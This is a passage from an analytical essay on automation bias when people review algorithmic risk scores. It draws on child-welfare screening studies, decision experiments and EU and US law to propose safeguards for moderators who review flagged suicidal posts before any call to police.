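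That last point affects how to read the study of the faulty scores, because its data ended in December 2017 and the interviews took place in 2021. If the workers were right about themselves, the people who caught so many errors in the tool's first 17 months might have caught fewer after several years of monitoring. Still, the county's Department of Human Services writes in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that supervisors regularly override the tool's defaults. By then the tool also had a default for dismissing reports when the score was 12 or lower and every child was at least seven.

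Supervisors also faced some pressure not to send investigators. Investigators complained to them about being sent to families for no good reason, and supervisors had trouble explaining their decisions because the investigators had never seen the score. One supervisor screened out a case with a score of 13 partly to spare investigators the work. A call screener guessed that the agency would need at least 50% more caseworkers if it followed only the tool. A moderator is unlikely to hear such complaints from the police.

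The workers' scepticism was not always well founded. The county told them little about how the tool worked because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. So they guessed scores as a game, or ran the tool with a relative left out to see what changed. They learned much this way, including that past reports raised the score. But they also thought larger families got higher scores, although having more children in fact lowered the score. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information, which encouraged distrust but did not help workers judge when to trust the tool.

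Kawakami and colleagues studied thirteen people in one office, so their findings cannot show how common pressured decisions are. They also did not count the cases in which workers gave in to the pressure.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies cannot establish whether children were better off because workers saw a score. Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this in *Better Together?*, in a large Colorado county. Over 17 months from November 2020, they randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to two groups, and workers could see scores for only one group.

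Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. Someone read out the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, and the team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past dealings with the agency and not on the new allegation. Managers encouraged but did not require teams to consult the score, and teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

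Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records. Admissions involving an injury were 21% lower when workers had access to the score, at about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Their main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six components in advance, but not the index that combines them. Giving workers the score probably helped to protect children, although the evidence is not overwhelming.

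Surprisingly, seeing the score helped without making teams more likely to investigate children with high scores. They investigated about 30% of children with or without it, but chose different children at each level of risk. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whose reports the team dismissed also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, which suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

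Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider what had changed. The teams' notes partly support this. When teams could see the score, they mentioned siblings or custody a little more often and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Most of the benefit came in difficult cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But seeing any number may simply have reminded teams to think about the family's past.

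Grimon and Mills could not directly test whether children would have done even better if the teams had always followed the score, because the law requires investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Using assumptions that favoured the tool, they estimated that it would have done no better alone than the teams did with it. Among children with the top score of 20 whose reports the team dismissed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could. A rule requiring teams to investigate those children would therefore have gained little.

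The trial is good evidence that reviewers can use a score as one piece of information without treating it as a verdict. Managers had prepared the workers for this before the trial with examples in which following the score would be a mistake, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no record, or a family with a long record and an allegation that did not amount to abuse. Workers also knew that the score summarized the past.

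A suicide-risk score calculated from a post offers much less, because it mostly repeats what the moderator is about to read. The Colorado score drew on years of records, so it could add to what the team learned from the allegation about that week. A closer equivalent would be a summary of the person's earlier posts, shown beside the new one.

The trial also did not test how teams would respond to a wrong score. The teams gave no sign of following high scores automatically, which is reassuring, but no one measured how often a misleading score changed a decision.

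### When review exists mainly on paper

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that human oversight is unlikely to protect people even when the reviewer has real discretion, because people are typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm's advice. It notes that American judges regularly depart from such advice, usually for the worse. The Colorado trial is evidence against this as a general rule, since the teams there constantly departed from the score and the children seem to have benefited.

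When workers have discretion, the decision depends on who makes it, even if everyone sees the same score. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found that senior workers on a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to send a case for investigation, even after accounting for the score and other features of the case. Experience may have taught senior workers to see dangers that newcomers missed, or it may have made them more careful to protect their own position.

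Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people is the usual example of the opposite problem. Software sorted people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but reportedly almost never did. It is hard to believe that so few categories needed correcting, given how much people's reasons for being out of work vary, although careful clerks would also have left correct categories alone.

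Some agencies have stopped using their tools. According to Cheng and colleagues, Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped privately developed child protection models after brief trials because the models made too many errors and nobody could see how they worked. Los Angeles later began introducing another model, from the team that built Allegheny's. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, and Grimon and Mills list Oregon among the states that held back because of worries about bias.

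Whether human review is a real check on a model seems to depend most on whether reviewers can get information the model did not have, or at least verify the information it used. Allegheny's workers had the caller's account and the original records, and Colorado's had the allegation. Facebook's specialist team came closer to having this access than its first reviewers did.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with a score without facing extra work or scrutiny. The Allegheny supervisors and the Colorado teams were both allowed to reject scores, but only the Allegheny supervisors had to explain their rejections in writing and knew that someone was counting them.

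Child protection agencies have a further, unplanned safeguard because they cannot investigate every family. The share of reports that Allegheny investigated stayed at around 45% after it introduced the tool, probably because its staff were already handling as many as they could. A worker there who accepts a doubtful case uses time that an investigator could have spent on another child, and so has a reason to ask whether the score is right. A moderator who sends police on a needless wellness check also uses someone's time, but the police force pays for it, not the moderator's company.

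## How to keep the reviewer's judgement independent

The child protection workers who handled scores well had information that the model lacked and some freedom to disagree with it. A platform can give its moderators some of both. Nobody appears to have tested the safeguards below on people who review suicidal posts, so the case for each rests on experiments with other tasks and on arithmetic. The safeguards also address different problems. Hiding the score, for example, may keep it from influencing how a moderator reads a post, but it doesn't help a moderator who already thinks the flag is wrong and is afraid to reject it.

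### Deciding before the score appears

If moderators anchor on the score, one remedy is to make them record their own judgement before they see it. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think it through. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test with AI, in which 199 online workers saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to choose an ingredient themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

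| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. When the AI was wrong, people who had no AI did best, which matters on a platform where more than 99 in 100 flags are false.

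Overall scores were almost identical with and without a forcing step, so the steps must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right, by about five percentage points on a rough calculation. In suicide review, that loss would mean missing a few more people in real danger.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), writing an answer before seeing the AI's did not reduce the harm from the AI's errors. People relied on the AI more when they did not have to take that step, possibly because it was so tiring that they welcomed the chance to stop thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, a task much closer to suicide review than choosing ingredients. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people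 who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* mentions research where such steps made automation bias worse.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a compulsory check can become a formality, or can make someone more attached to a mistaken first view. A moderator who has just written that a post is harmless may be slower to accept a correct high-risk score.

Forcing steps also take time. A 30-second wait on each of the invented platform's 10,089 flags would add 84 hours of work. If the wait applied only to the 572 posts that an independent reviewer wanted to escalate, it would add less than five hours. Moderators may resent the wait in either case, as Buçinca's participants did. However, *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports one researcher's view that professionals in high-stakes work may accept such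 friction more readily than consumers.

On this evidence, having moderators decide before they see the score is a weak protection against their being swayed by it. It is still worth doing for some cases, because it leaves a record of whether a moderator who accepted a false alarm had already judged the person to be at risk or deferred to the score.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

Withholding the score makes it easier for reviewers to judge independently. *Suicide Risk Assessments* argues that a "high risk" rating can anchor a clinician's later dealings with a patient. Reviewers lose little information when the hidden score mostly repeats the post, but they lose more in a hospital, where it may summarise years of records. The Colorado teams' routine of hearing the allegation before seeing the score is a sensible compromise.

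If a company shows reviewers the AI's output, the wording matters. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical help and police for people in mental health crises. Their choices were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased model recommended which service to call, both groups chose police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the advice came as a descriptive flag instead, their choices stayed unbiased. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* explains that the flag indicated a perceived risk of violence, and that participants did not know the advice could be biased.

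"This post may express suicidal intent" is probably safer wording for a flag than "Contact emergency services". Few experiments come as close to a moderator's decision as this one, in which participants chose whether to involve the police. But they had to send somebody, whereas a moderator can leave the person alone. They also saw flags on only some cases, while nearly every post in a moderator's queue may have one.

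Adding an explanation is a less reliable fix. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI was easier than doing the task unaided. By that standard, a link to three earlier posts in which the writer mentioned exams would help a moderator because it is quick to check, but highlighting "I'm done" would not help because the moderator would still have to work out what the writer meant.

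*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that showing only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Its participants had to find the shortest path through a network or correct spelling and grammar, so they could check their answers in a way that moderators cannot.

A platform could sort flagged posts into a few broad bands of urgency and shuffle the posts within each band, so that a post's place in the queue doesn't reveal its hidden score. If moderators clear a band in ten minutes, shuffling delays each post in it by at most ten minutes.

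Some companies will prefer to train their staff rather than change the screen. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, and suggests that training in decision-making and AI can reduce automation bias. But people who enter a military academy differ from the public in many other ways. The trained physicians in Pakistan also still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice.

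### Mixing other posts into the queue

Adding unflagged posts to the queue would make it harder for moderators to infer a hidden score, but only if the added posts look like plausible flags. Posts chosen at random would mostly be ordinary ones, such as holiday photos and football scores. They would also rarely reveal people the model missed. On the invented platform, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a dangerous one.

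Posts that scored just below the threshold would serve both purposes better, but their writers would lose some privacy because staff would read posts that the system had not flagged as dangerous.

Old posts with known answers can also test whether reviewers defer to the model. Airport security has long tested its staff by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, and a platform could similarly slip old posts into the queue. Suppose it inserts 200 posts that the model scored highly but specialists agree are harmless. At the error rates in the invented example, a team that judges independently would escalate about 10 of them, while a team that defers on one flag in ten would escalate about 29. Chance would rarely explain a gap that large.

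Adding posts already known to be dangerous to the review queue would show how often moderators miss real cases, and might help those who spend all day clearing false flags stay alert. The software must intercept every test post before it reaches the police. The correct answers need a more reliable source than an earlier moderator's decision, or moderators will score well by repeating old mistakes. Good test posts are those where responders reported back, or where several specialists agreed without seeing the AI score or one another's opinions.

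### A second reader who does not know the first decision

A platform could hide the first reviewer's verdict from its specialist team by sending the team dismissed posts as well as escalated ones. On the invented platform, a specialist would read the 572 posts the first reviewer wanted to escalate and 572 that the reviewer had dismissed. This would add 1,144 readings, or about 11%.

If the platform called the police only when both readers agreed, and their mistakes were unrelated, false calls would fall from 500 to 25 and true calls from 72 to 58. False calls would really fall by less, because a second careful reader is likely to misjudge the same harmless posts as the first. If the second reader rejected half of the first reader's false alarms and a tenth of the true alarms, the platform would make 250 false calls and 65 true ones. The share of true calls would rise from 12.6% to about 21%,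 but seven more people would go without help.

Specialists should still see extra information about the writer, and only their colleague's verdict should be hidden from them. Even then, two readers could become careless if each assumes that the other will catch any mistake.

### Making it safe to reject a flag

None of this helps a moderator who reads the post correctly and then calls the police out of fear. An independent reviewer on the invented platform dismisses 9,517 flags and is wrong about 18 of them. If the company punishes those 18 decisions, its reviewers will soon dismiss very little, so it has to judge a dismissal by whether the moderator read the thread and gave a sensible reason. The direct evidence for such protection is thin, and comes mainly from the HealthPartners case manager who felt relief when written guidance allowed staff to use their discretion. This protection may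 also shelter some careless work, so it should depend on a written reason.

Agreeing with the model should not take less paperwork than disagreeing, as it did in Allegheny County. A platform could ask moderators to write two sentences whether they call the police or close the case.

Auditors who review cases only after a death will find dismissals that look like serious mistakes, because almost any sad post looks like a warning to someone who knows the outcome. A fairer audit would select both calls to police and dismissals at random, and hide the score and the outcome from the auditor at first. It would count a needless call as an error, though a forgivable one if the post was alarming. Such an audit takes staff time, and the company has to find out which calls were needless.

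Moderators also need options between calling the police and doing nothing. In the slides *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*, Marks recommends linking predictions only to "soft touch" interventions and avoiding "firm hand" ones. Soft options could include a helpline number, a private message asking whether the user is all right, or an alert to someone the user has chosen, as with Trusted Contact.

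The earlier cut-off for acting, H / (H + B), shows why this relieves the pressure. With a benefit 50 times the harm, the cut-off for a police visit was about 2%. If a private message does a hundredth of the harm of a needless visit and a fifth of the good of a justified one, its cut-off is about 0.1%. A post that the independent reviewer judges safe still has a 0.19% chance of real danger, which falls between the two cut-offs, so the moderator could reasonably send a message without calling the police. The risk is that a nervous moderator will also send only a message when somebody needs an ambulance.

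### When someone is attempting suicide now

Each of these checks takes time, which a person who has taken an overdose may not have. This is a serious objection to second readers, and it is strongest in cases where calling the police does the most good.

Whether to wait depends on how likely the danger is. Let L be the benefit that a person in danger loses because of the delay, and s the share of false alarms that the second reader would stop. If the second reader never rejects a true alarm, waiting is worthwhile when

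(1 − p) × s × H > p × L

Suppose s is one half. For a post that one independent reviewer considers dangerous, p is 12.6%, and waiting makes sense as long as the delay does a person in danger less than about 3.5 times the harm of a needless visit. For a livestream in which the reviewer is 90% sure, the delay would have to do less than an eighteenth of the harm of a needless visit, and hardly any delay during a suicide attempt could do so little.

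A fast route is therefore justified when the reviewer can see an attempt in progress, or when the person says they have already taken an overdose or have the means in hand and are about to use them. One reviewer should be able to call for help immediately, while a colleague checks the decision as responders travel and cancels the call if it was a mistake. The reviewer should base the call on something they have seen or read and can point to. A score alone, even 0.99, should not be enough, because reviewers using the fast route would then be deferring to the score again.

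Moderators under pressure might start describing every doubtful post as a live attempt. The company would have to track what share of calls took the fast route and how often responders found an attempt when they arrived.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and to disregard or reverse that output. The law requires a separate check by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with some exceptions.

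In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act's rule on awareness of automation bias is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for placing the duty on the company that supplies the system, although over-reliance happens at the organisation that uses it and is partly caused there. That organisation must assign competent people to oversight, but the awareness rule does not cover its workloads or incentives. A moderator who knows about automation bias and can override the score could still call the police for fear of being dismissed. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the rule will be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer was biased often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

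Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the amended dates on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules for most of the sensitive uses of AI, including emergency dispatch, start on 2 December 2027. A hospital score that legally counts as a medical device could fall under a later date, 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

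It is doubtful whether the rules will cover suicide detection on platforms. The relevant category covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sends out emergency services. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that predicts emergencies when nobody has called for help falls into this category only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. A platform could argue that its software only chooses posts for staff to read, but that argument would be weaker if the software also recommended a police visit or worked out where to send one.

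Human review alone would not exempt the platform from being classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes software that moves urgent calls up a queue as high-risk, even though a person decides what to do about them. It also classes a chatbot that triages people contacting emergency mental health services as high-risk, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT is not that kind of service. The Commission's guidelines are a non-binding draft with no timetable for adoption, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

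Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. A request for a police visit that software made on its own would probably count as such a decision, but one that a person had genuinely decided on would not. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply to a platform whose moderators nearly always followed the score. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a separate package to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process.

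American state laws on chatbots focus on what the user sees. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a similar protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. As passed in 2025, neither law requires human review of a flagged conversation or a call to the police.

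### Whether human oversight can make a bad tool acceptable

Rules like Article 22 give companies a legal reason to put a person between the model and the decision. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. If people cannot catch the errors, the requirement makes a flawed tool look safe and lets the institution that bought it and the company that sold it blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green was writing about governments, but his argument also applies to technology companies' promises of human review.

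Whether a reviewer prevents needless calls to police depends on what the platform would do without one. On the invented platform, a reviewer who defers on half the flags makes 5,249 false calls, whereas software acting alone would make 9,999. The reviewer therefore prevents 4,750 false calls if the software would otherwise call the police by itself. But it is hard to imagine Facebook announcing in 2017 that an algorithm would send officers to people's homes with nobody checking. If the realistic alternative was to make no calls about posts that only the software had flagged, the promise of review made all 5,249 false calls possible, along with 81 calls about people in real danger.

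Green proposes requiring institutions to justify a tool before they use it and to open that justification to public scrutiny. The justification would have to include evidence that people can oversee the tool in the way the policy assumes. For a suicide-risk score, a company could gather much of this evidence in a few months.

### A test that a platform could run

The company would randomly assign moderators to work with the score visible or hidden for several weeks. Switching moderators between the two from post to post would be simpler, but habits might carry over, as they seem to have done in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. Both groups would review real flags mixed with known cases, some of which would carry a deliberately wrong score. Live attempts would always take the fast route.

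After reading each known case and a sample of the real ones, moderators would answer two separate questions: whether they believe the person is in imminent danger, and what they want to do. Their managers should not see individual answers to the first question, or a moderator who calls the police out of fear will learn to answer "yes". The company would also ask responders what they found.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a bad result would suggest |
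|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the model is wrong | Share of safe posts with high scores that moderators believe are dangerous, with the score visible and hidden | The score is changing beliefs |
| Calls against recorded judgement | Share of posts judged safe on which moderators still want to call the police | Moderators are acting under pressure |
| Calls that found danger | Share of followed-up calls in which responders found a person in danger | Review lets through too many false alarms |
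| Missed cases | Share of known dangerous posts that moderators dismiss | Review is stopping too many true alarms |

Suppose each group sees 200 known safe posts. Moderators who cannot see the score escalate 10, all of which they believe are dangerous. Those who can see it escalate 29 but believe only 17 of these are dangerous. The visible score led to 19 extra false alarms, 7 from changed beliefs and 12 from pressure. Hiding the score might prevent both kinds in this case. But if moderators without the score also called the police about posts they thought were safe, the company would have to look at its discipline and audits.

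Following up real calls is harder, because it needs the responders' cooperation. They could fill in a short form, agreed in advance, recording only whether the person was in immediate danger, distressed but safe for now, not in danger, or impossible to find, and whether the visit caused any harm. A trip to hospital should not count as proof of danger. A random sample of calls would be enough. If Meta got reliable answers on 500 randomly chosen referrals out of its 19,000 a year, and responders had found real danger in 12.6% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

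The number of missed cases will remain the least certain measure, because responders do not visit people whose posts a moderator dismissed, and the company may never learn that one of them attempted suicide. The known dangerous posts can test whether moderators recognise danger that specialists recognise, but they cannot help find danger that specialists also miss.

A company can read its override rate off its logs, but publishing that rate can't replace this work because it doesn't show whether reviewers reject the right flags. The independent reviewer in the invented example rejects 94% of flags and makes 72 true calls and 500 false ones. A reviewer who picked 572 flags at random to call the police about would also reject 94%, but would make about 5 true calls and 567 false ones.
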